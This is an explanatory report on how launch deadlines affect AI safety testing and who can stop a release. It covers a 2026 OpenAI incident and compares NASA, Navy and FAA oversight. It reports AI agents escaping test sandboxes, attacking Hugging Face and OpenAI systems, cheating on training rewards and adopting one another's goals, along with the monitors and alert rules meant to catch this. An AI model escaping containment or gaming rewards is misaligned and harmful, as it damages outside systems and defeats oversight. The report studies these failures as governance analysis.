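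### What the schedule can explain

Some of the causes have no obvious connection to a release date and could have arisen at a company with no deadline. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, that the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and that they adopted goals from one another.

The lack of monitoring is closer to the employees' complaints. OpenAI had automated monitors that flagged dangerous plans in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. These monitors covered many of OpenAI's most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach.

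OpenAI therefore confirms that monitoring was missing but gives a different reason from the one in the executives' reported reply. In its August 18 statement on the pace of development, OpenAI said it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. Both explanations could be true, since a company with a launch deadline has a reason to monitor only the most worrying work if monitoring everything would slow the tests down.

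The monitoring OpenAI introduced afterwards uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, although this varies between types of work. If a company's computing power is fixed and determines how long its tests take, monitoring would extend five weeks of testing to six, a delay that an executive trying to protect a launch date would notice.

The launch schedule is a less convincing explanation for the choice of model. OpenAI says that an internal research model was responsible for most of the attack, and that it did not intend to release this model, so there was no launch date to meet. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a version of one that OpenAI sells. The schedule may still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI tested both models in the same environment, and decisions made to speed up one model's release could have left that environment less secure for the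 other. No published evidence shows that this happened.

METR's investigation can't settle the question. It focused on how the agents behaved between July 7 and July 13, and its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the company's plans to fix the problems. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. They learned a great deal about why agents joined the attack, but they were not there to find out why managers had left the tests unmonitored. OpenAI's summary of the causes does not mention release dates, though a company has an interest in describing such a failure as technical.

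Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, in which their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. The companies may have been hurrying, but they may also have underestimated what their models could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, a research organisation, told the New York Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI because of its poor security and sloppy training. He added that other companies were not much better.

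### Would the protections have worked?

OpenAI says that if its late-August monitoring system had been running in July, it would have detected the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A day's warning might well have been enough. But the result probably overstates what OpenAI's monitors could have done before the breach, because the company had since improved the system using what it learned from the attack. The employees had also written months earlier, and nobody outside the company knows what they proposed or whether OpenAI could have had it working by July.

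An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On June 27, staff received one, correctly traced it to the agents and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this might have helped more that day than another monitor.

Turning on the safeguards in customers' versions would probably have helped a great deal. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, a model's tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. However, the July tests were supposed to measure what models could do with fewer restrictions. The testers could have added monitoring without defeating this purpose, but some other safeguards would have changed what they were measuring.

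Employees warned about monitoring, executives reportedly cited the release schedule as the reason to proceed, and unmonitored tests later went badly wrong. This evidence indicates that OpenAI missed a chance to reduce the risk, but nobody has shown that the protections the employees wanted would have prevented the breach. More of the correspondence may become public because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, and California has sued.

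### The effect on OpenAI's schedule

If executives left out monitoring to save time, they lost much more time later. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then had to decide separately for each type of work whether that work could safely restart. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it.

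OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the Black Hat security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

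OpenAI's second reason to slow down was Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of tests. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

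Astra did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face, but another model from the same family broke into OpenAI's systems on July 19, using material that other agents had left behind.

By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant amount of work was still waiting. OpenAI had to move each type of work to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment research first, which helped protect that research from the delay. If it had started with the work most useful for a launch, safety researchers would have waited longest and might have had to catch up just before the release.

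OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. It did not publish a total, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated the cost of computing power for investigating the breach alone at $4 million to $15 million. Forlini also reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety concerns.

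On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access over the following week. The release came 27 days after OpenAI announced the restrictions, but nobody outside the company can calculate how long it was delayed, if at all, because OpenAI had never published the original launch date. If OpenAI had planned to release Astra in mid-August, for example, the model was about three weeks late, but if it had always planned on early September, all the extra security work fit into the existing schedule.

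The new protections failed over the weekend of September 19–20, when agents escaped from a sandbox again and OpenAI paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). According to 凤凰网, a review then found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed. OpenAI had therefore released Astra before solving the problem of keeping its models isolated during tests. This suggests that a month was too short to fix the research systems, though it doesn't mean the version customers used was unsafe, since that version ran with more safeguards.

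On September 28, OpenAI also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that it had been expected in October. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers already had a new model by then, which made waiting easier than it would have been in August.

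### A reaction to the breach?

OpenAI described the new safeguards as part of a general tightening of standards as models became more capable. It told reporters in August that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it said the breach had shown how urgent they were.

Under the safety framework's rule for Critical models, the findings about Astra would have slowed its development even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face. But some measures clearly followed from the breach. OpenAI says it stopped the riskiest research activity immediately afterwards, and in its August 26 account it describes its stronger safeguards as a response to both the incident and Astra's abilities. The breach and the findings about Astra came within three weeks of each other, and outsiders can't separate their effects on the schedule.

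The reason OpenAI slowed down matters for future launches. If it was mainly a written rule, the rule should have the same effect next time. If executives accepted a delay only because of a public break-in, they may become less patient as the memory fades, as NASA's managers did in the years after the Challenger accident.

### Staff dissent in the autumn

The pauses did not satisfy some OpenAI employees. In an October essay for *The Atlantic*, David Robinson gave reasons for resigning from the company's safety staff after three and a half years. Robinson had helped draft the safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The essay described a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

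Robinson also criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. This makes launch dates easier to keep, because the company can finish some safety work after release. It can also reveal problems that no test would have found. Robinson argued that advanced AI now needs safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power, where learning from failures in use can lead to too many deaths.

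An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The events of August and September support this, but Robinson's complaint was about the launches that went ahead. Robinson was unusually well placed to see how OpenAI prepares a release, although Reuters quotes no passage in which Robinson identifies a particular check that was cut short to meet a launch date.

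In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on debates inside both companies, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

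These employees were worried about more than deadlines. If nobody knows how to control a model, an extra month of testing may only confirm that the company shouldn't release it. Some people at the companies proposed keeping such models for internal use, which would remove the pressure of a public launch date. But internal models can still be dangerous, and one was behind most of the July attack. Managers could also still set deadlines for finishing a training run or starting to use a model in research.

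OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson said Anthropic had, for example, delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a recent model so that it could improve security. The published account does not name the model or say how long the delay lasted.

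Delaying pretraining is a sensible response to a security problem, because the company can finish the protections before it has a powerful model to contain. But if the launch date stays the same, the delay leaves less time for testing. Anthropic has not said whether it also moved that model's launch date.

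## Who has the power to stop a launch

The two OpenAI employees who complained about unmonitored tests in 2026 could write to executives but could not stop the tests. Usually only a few of the many people who can object to a launch can also stop it. People in spaceflight, the navy and aviation have argued for decades, mostly after accidents, about who should have that power.

Five questions help to compare their answers with those of AI developers:

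- Does the safety body answer to someone other than the person in charge of the launch? Otherwise its boss wants the date kept.
- Does it control its own budget and its members' careers? A reviewer whose pay depends on the launch team has a reason to be agreeable.
- Does it see everything, including results that embarrass the people who produced them?
- Is its "no" binding?
- If somebody overrides it, does anyone record this and show it to others?

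### Technical authority at NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized the structure of the shuttle programme as well as its managers. The programme controlled its own schedule, budget and technical requirements, so the people who could waive a safety rule also benefited from doing so.

The Board recommended a separate technical authority. It would write the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could grant exemptions. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

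If NASA had had such a body in October 2002, engineers with no stake in the Node 2 date would have decided how to classify the foam loss on STS-112, and the programme manager's board could not have given it a milder label. The engineers might still have believed that foam was harmless, since most people at NASA did.

NASA's technical authority has three branches, for engineering, safety, and health, which are funded from outside the programmes they review. A programme manager still decides whether to accept a safety risk, but first needs the technical authority's formal agreement that the risk is acceptable. The astronauts, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent. Anyone who disagrees can file a formal dissent, which can go up to NASA's administrator.

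NASA's administrator can overrule everyone else on a launch, and Michael Griffin used that power in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off its external fuel tank. Griffin decided to launch anyway, partly because NASA had to retire the shuttle in 2010 and a delay in 2006 could mean rushing later flights. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on record but did not fight the decision further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

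Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but that is only weak evidence that Griffin was right, just as a few harmless foam losses before Columbia were weak evidence that foam was safe. The process was still much better than the one before STS-113, when participants settled a disagreement about foam by changing a phrase. In 2006, the head of the agency publicly took responsibility for a known risk, and everyone knew who had disagreed.

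Boeing's Starliner capsule was a harder test of the system. It carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024 for a trial flight planned to last about eight days. Helium leaked, and several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring the crew home, but NASA was not and decided in August to return the capsule empty. The astronauts came back on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

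NASA therefore refused to rely on a contractor's confidence, even though this badly hurt the programme. However, the agency's investigation, published in February 2026, strongly criticised how the astronauts had come to be on board. It blamed poor leadership and culture as well as faulty hardware and inadequate testing, and NASA put the flight in its most serious category of mishap. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and engineers had not fully established why. NASA badly wanted a second company that could fly astronauts, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said this had influenced decisions.

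By then NASA had had technical authorities for almost two decades. They evidently did not stop the agency from flying people on a system with unexplained failures, which is close to what happened with the foam. Independent reviewers with a separate budget can still share a programme's hopes and assumptions.

### The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme

The Columbia investigators cited the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as an example of how to keep safety separate from schedule. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank during deep-diving trials in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators of the sinking thought a pipe joint had probably burst. Before Thresher left the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of its joints with ultrasound, a small fraction of the total, and about 14% of those tested were below standard.

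SUBSAFE divides power among three parties. A programme manager is responsible for getting the submarine built on time and within budget. A technical authority sets the standards and decides which designs and repairs meet them. A separate safety and quality office audits the work. If a part doesn't meet its specification, the programme manager can choose the cheapest or fastest remedy, but only from those the technical authority considers acceptable.

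The Navy also requires "objective quality evidence", which means records of measurements, tests or inspections that somebody else can verify. An experienced engineer's assurance does not count. If the evidence for a critical part is missing, the Navy does not certify the submarine, even if nobody has found a fault. The people who want to dive therefore have to show that the submarine is safe.

SUBSAFE's record is very good. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has not lost any submarine with SUBSAFE certification. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board, was not certified. The Navy had postponed some of the Scorpion's SUBSAFE work to shorten an overhaul, though the cause of the sinking is still disputed.

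Submarine design, materials and training also improved after 1963, so the separation of powers can't be the only reason the losses stopped. But they stopped so completely that the separation probably helped.

SUBSAFE works partly because its scope is narrow. It covers the parts that keep water out and allow a flooding submarine to surface, and engineers can write measurable standards for these. SUBSAFE also depends on honest records, because auditors can't refuse certification over a defect that the paperwork conceals. For decades, until 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State falsified strength tests on steel for the Navy's submarines.

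### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, does not have enough staff to check every part of a new design, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the findings on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing selected and managed them, paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

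Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor.

The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and had worked hard to cut costs, keep the MAX on schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing had also agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX, so any finding that led regulators to require that training would have been expensive.

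In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. In the survey, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey didn't measure how often pressure changed a finding, but the 29% figure suggests that Boeing's managers would have heard about only part of the problem.

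The FAA also lacked some relevant safety information. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not shared this with the FAA. And when some of the FAA's own experts wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, FAA managers sided with Boeing.

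Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses, and those employees can contact the agency directly. Managers who interfere with their work can face civil penalties, and manufacturers must disclose more information about critical systems.

Congress made it illegal to interfere with the reviewers, but Boeing kept control of their careers. An expert panel created under the law reviewed Boeing in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation had left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against reviewers, but that they could still do so, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides who is laid off first.

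### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is the body closest to the evidence about a model. According to an appendix to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone they designate) appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. Leadership also decides what resources safety work gets and appoints the group's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs to make.

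The group makes recommendations, but the leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", presumably to stop it from blocking a launch by failing to reach a conclusion, but this also means that an executive in a hurry doesn't have to wait for its conclusion. The group is expected to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

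The arrangement does better on record-keeping. OpenAI says it will document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The company would therefore have a record if an executive rejected the group's advice. The public would learn of the rejection only if OpenAI included it in its published explanation of the launch.

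It is less clear who at OpenAI now has a full view of the risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that OpenAI had assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to separate senior staff. If the newspaper is right, no single team sees all the risks. OpenAI answered that the leaders of this work all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, so at least one person should have a full view.

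The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, sits above the leadership. OpenAI (2025) stated in February that the committee could delay a major release until any safety concerns were resolved. The committee's powers became more formal that October, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

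The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee stays with the nonprofit and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. This power matters because thresholds cover only the dangers that someone anticipated. The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

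The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get. According to Fortune (2025), this includes information about AI safety decisions.

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions and requests for more data had held up models many other times. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes the testimony. This is the best public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI's management has slowed one of its launches, although OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when or why. The committee may seldom need to refuse a launch if it can delay one by asking for data.

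Not For Private Gain nevertheless doubts that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's. The conditions gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who served only the nonprofit, and by September it had not named one. It had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

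The power to halt a release is of little use during testing if nobody tells the committee what is happening there. After the July breach, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but it has not said whether the committee knew beforehand about the agents' message board or the employees' warnings.

### The unfinished rewrite of OpenAI's rules

These decision rights date from April 2025. The governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law refers to the same appendix. By August OpenAI was rewriting its main framework, most of which Axios reported dated from 2023. At the end of September it was still working out how to codify its new practices. The initial guidelines it published then call for more safety documentation during training, but extra documentation doesn't in itself change who makes the final decision on a release.

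In the old text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections for Astra, the company's first model at that level, but OpenAI released Astra in September without having published the update.

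OpenAI can argue that it specified safeguards outside the framework, though Not For Private Gain calls them improvised. Either way, under the framework, OpenAI's leadership decided whether they were good enough while the company was preparing to launch. SUBSAFE's standards exist before anyone asks for a particular submarine to dive, whereas OpenAI wrote part of the standard for Astra when the model was already awaiting launch.

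Later that month, OpenAI did withhold a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership or the board's committee made the decision. The case shows that the company will sometimes withhold a model, but not that any safety body could have forced it to.

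OpenAI has also given teams much further down the company the power to stop work. Under the rule for serious alerts that OpenAI announced in August, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't quickly rule out a problem, without having to persuade an executive first. The rule covers training and testing, but not the decision to release.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

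The first generation of safety policies was vague about who could stop a launch. In an early comparison of three of them, METR found that the developers intended to "explore" accountability mechanisms such as oversight by boards or third parties.

Anthropic's policy became more specific, and the versions in force during 2025 had the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The same two people made the final decision on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The policy did not set out what would happen if they disagreed. Jared Kaplan, who took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he understands the models very well but is not independent of the people building them.

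Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose some of its directors. The trust can therefore influence who runs Anthropic, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch that is a week away. The 2025 policy gave the board and the trust a role in oversight and let staff report breaches anonymously.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* names three internal councils, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google as a whole, that may review the company's plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. The framework does not specify whether a council can block a release if the chief executive objects. This gap matters because in 2023 the manager of the group that reviewed Bard reportedly removed a recommendation to block its launch.

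The table applies the five questions to each design. The entries for Boeing describe the period before the 2020 law, and those for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are based on their 2025 policies.

| Safety body | Answers to someone other than the launch manager? | Controls its budget and careers? | Sees everything? | Is its "no" binding? | Are overrides recorded and seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
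| NASA technical authorities | Yes | Mostly | Not always | On the programme, but not on the administrator | Yes |
| Navy SUBSAFE authorities | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, through audits | Yes, within a narrow scope | Yes, within the Navy |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Partly | No | No | Only on paper | Not reliably |
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | No | No | Unclear | No | Inside the company |
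| OpenAI board committee | Yes, though most directors sit on both boards | No known staff | Has a right to information | Yes, on paper | No public record |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer | Partly | Not stated | Probably | Shared with the chief executive | Inside the company |
| Google DeepMind councils | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Of the four bodies at AI developers, OpenAI's board committee has the strongest formal power to stop a launch, but it is the furthest from the work. The Safety Advisory Group is close to the work but has no power to stop a launch. Neither NASA nor the Navy separates knowledge of the work from authority as sharply.

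Reviewers' power in practice can differ from what is written. Google DeepMind's councils may be able to stop a launch even though that power is not stated, and Boeing's reviewers were weaker than their formal role suggested. But an employee who wants to object two days before a launch needs to know whose refusal can stop it, and an unwritten rule is easy to reinterpret at that point.

### The case against a strong veto

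One good reason to hesitate before giving every safety body a binding veto is that reviewers make mistakes too.

Suppose a company considers releasing 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its executives, deciding alone, stop 7 of the dangerous models and 5% of the 90 safe ones. The company then gives a veto to a reviewer who also catches 70% of dangerous models but knows the technology less well and would stop 10% of safe ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the executives', the number of dangerous models released falls from 3 to about 1, but the number of safe models stopped rises from 4 or 5 to about 13.

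The veto has prevented about two dangerous releases and delayed between eight and nine safe ones. It is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about four times as much harm as a needless delay. That is plainly true when the risk is catastrophic, but may not be for an ordinary fault, such as a chatbot that is sometimes rude.

By the same calculation, a veto adds only delay if the reviewer relies on the same test results as the executives and makes the same assumptions, because both will miss the same three dangerous models. The Starliner and foam cases suggest that this happens. Formal independence therefore helps little unless reviewers can also look for evidence themselves.

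A veto can also put pressure on the person who holds it. When the booster company's engineers advised against launching Challenger in the cold, a senior NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which in effect gave the contractor a veto. NASA's managers challenged the engineers' reasoning, and the company's managers asked for a private discussion and withdrew the objection half an hour later. If NASA had been willing to overrule the contractor, it would at least have had to take responsibility for the decision, but instead the paperwork showed that everybody agreed.

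The effect of a refusal on a reviewer's career matters as much as the reviewer's formal power. Stopping a launch will make a reviewer unpopular, and an employee who expects to be punished for it may never object. An advisory body can sometimes be franker because its objection doesn't stop the launch. In 2006, Scolese and O'Connor could refuse their approval knowing that Griffin would make the decision and take responsibility for it.

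Defenders of executive control also argue that somebody has to weigh the whole decision, including the harm delay can cause, for instance if a new model fixes a security flaw in the one customers are using. A safety reviewer who gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for successful launches will tend to be too cautious, while executives answer to courts, customers and shareholders for both. But executives don't bear all the harm if a dangerous model escapes their control, and nearly every case of a hurried launch involves leaders who were in theory weighing the whole decision but were thinking mostly about the date.

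The Navy's division of labour addresses much of this objection. The programme manager controls cost and schedule, and the technical authority decides only what is acceptable. An AI developer's safety body could likewise find that a model is acceptable for a limited group of users, or without its voice feature, or that only an earlier version is ready. The chief executive could then choose among those options and set the launch date. OpenAI had an option of this kind for GPT-4o, a fallback plan to launch a version that the team had already tested.

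Releasing anything outside those options would require the board to override the reviewers, with the reasons in writing and the reviewers' objection attached. The chief executive could still request an override a week before a launch, but the decision would rest with people who had not chosen the date.

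## Rules for timing safety assessments

A reviewer who can refuse a launch still needs enough time to judge whether to do so. The people who set the schedule usually decide how much time the reviewer gets. Several kinds of rules can limit their choice, and these differ mainly in what gets delayed or cut when development runs late.

### Setting the date after the tests

Under the simplest rule, a company doesn't announce a launch date until the model has passed its safety tests. Managers can still estimate when that will be, but nobody books an event or briefs customers based on the estimate. If testers find a problem in the last week, the company can fix it without missing an announced date.

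Waiting until testing ends to announce a launch date removes one of the main reasons for shortening a test or softening a finding just before a launch. However, customers get little notice, and the company may have to reserve servers without knowing when it will need them. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy prohibits the company from announcing a date before testing ends.

OpenAI used something like this rule for training in August 2026. It kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs and tests had produced "more evidence of alignment", and gave no start date. An open-ended delay was easier because no customers were waiting for the run.

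A company can also set a date for a decision instead of a launch. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic wanted its safety measures to keep up with the pace of development.

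In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The January decision will test that willingness, because being satisfied is a matter of judgement and customers will by then have been expecting the model for six weeks.

A company can follow this rule and still put its staff under pressure, because a private deadline can rush people too. NASA's managers did not need a public countdown to know what headquarters wanted. The company also decides what counts as passing, so it could lower the standard after seeing the results.

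To prevent that, a company has to write the standard first. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels for each major risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, according to extracts published by METR. OpenAI sets threshold scores in advance for its automated tests, and a model that reaches a threshold may have a dangerous capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and can conclude that the model doesn't have the capability. That flexibility is useful when a test is faulty, but the group could also use it to choose a convenient interpretation shortly before a launch.

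### Minimum testing periods

A minimum testing period guarantees a set number of days between finishing a model and launching it. It would have prevented OpenAI from squeezing the main tests of GPT-4o into a week. If developers finish a model two weeks late, the company has to postpone the launch instead of shortening the tests.

A sound rule would start the testing period only when testers have the final model, its safeguards, and the computing power and tools to test them. Otherwise, a company could count time spent on an early checkpoint, or time when testers had the model but not the means to test it.

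A developer can also avoid the rule by calling a release a minor update. OpenAI's framework requires the full process for an incremental update if its capabilities have increased more than expected, but the company may not discover the increase unless it tests the update.

Managers also tend to treat a minimum as the plan. If the rule is four weeks, they will probably schedule four, even for a model that needs ten. No single number suits every test, either. In explaining its 2026 policy changes, Anthropic (2026) described supporting a large laboratory trial to learn how much AI could help with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

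A minimum period long enough for a trial like that could delay each model until its successor was ready, but a shorter one would let the company release the model before the best evidence arrived. A company could reduce this problem by specifying which tests must finish before launch, as well as a minimum number of days. It would still need to decide what to assume about the model while a slower study continued. The cautious choice is to apply the stronger safeguards, as Anthropic says it did when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

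Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's current policy sets a minimum number of days for testing a model before release.

### Reports at fixed intervals

Anthropic now schedules its main safety report separately from its launches. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the combined dangers of Anthropic's models and the protections against them, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model.

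Under this arrangement, the main report's writers don't have to finish it in the week of a launch. The arrangement also covers models that have no launch. A report must include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and certain other internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic began using such a model between reports, the next one must explain how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has sections on unreleased models and on the review before internal use.

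The weakness of a fixed-interval rule is that a release doesn't have to wait for the safety report. When OpenAI released Deep Research weeks before its safety report in 2025, critics could object that the report was late. Under a fixed-interval rule, customers may use a model for months before its full report appears without the developer breaking any promise.

Anthropic's policy partly closes this gap. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks at the same time. If it concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, the analysis is due within 30 days. Launch dates therefore again put pressure on the analysis of models that most need careful study, and Anthropic decides which models those are.

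### One delay under three rules

The table shows how each rule affects the developer that planned 20 weeks of building and six weeks of testing, with a launch at the end of week 26. In this example, building takes 24 weeks and the company changes nothing else.

| Rule | Launch | Testing before launch | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed launch date | Week 26 | 2 weeks | Testing |
| Minimum of six weeks' testing | Week 30 | 6 weeks | The launch date |
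| Minimum of four weeks' testing | Week 28 | 4 weeks | Half from each |
| Fixed-interval report, due in week 39 | Week 26 | 2 weeks | Testing before launch, but little of the report |

Under the fixed-interval rule, the delay in building the model cuts the assessors' time between the finished model and the report from 19 weeks to 15, a loss of about a fifth. The testers still lose two thirds of their time before the launch. If the assessors find a danger in week 35 that the testers missed in week 26, the public will already have been using the model for nine weeks.

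Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes the company's models as of a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. If a report due at the end of week 27 had a coverage date at the end of week 23, it would not cover a model released in week 26. If the next report came six months later, in week 53, that model could be in use for 27 weeks before a regular report covered it. The separate analysis for significantly more capable models would cover it sooner only if Anthropic judged that the model qualified.

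A minimum assessment period therefore protects a release better, while assessments at fixed intervals protect the quality of a broad report and keep internal models under review. A company could use both.

### Deadlines for the assessors

One objection to fixed intervals is that they create their own deadlines, and Anthropic's early experience supports it. Its first policy, adopted in 2023, required evaluations every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late.

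Anthropic said its teams had used the three days to improve "elicitation", or getting a model to show its full abilities, and that this made the evaluations better. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It wrote in the policy's change log that the three-month cycle had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. The new rule could also require an assessment sooner after a large enough increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with more efficient training methods.

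The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the models, and it did not blame the schedule, but a team might leave such refinements until last.

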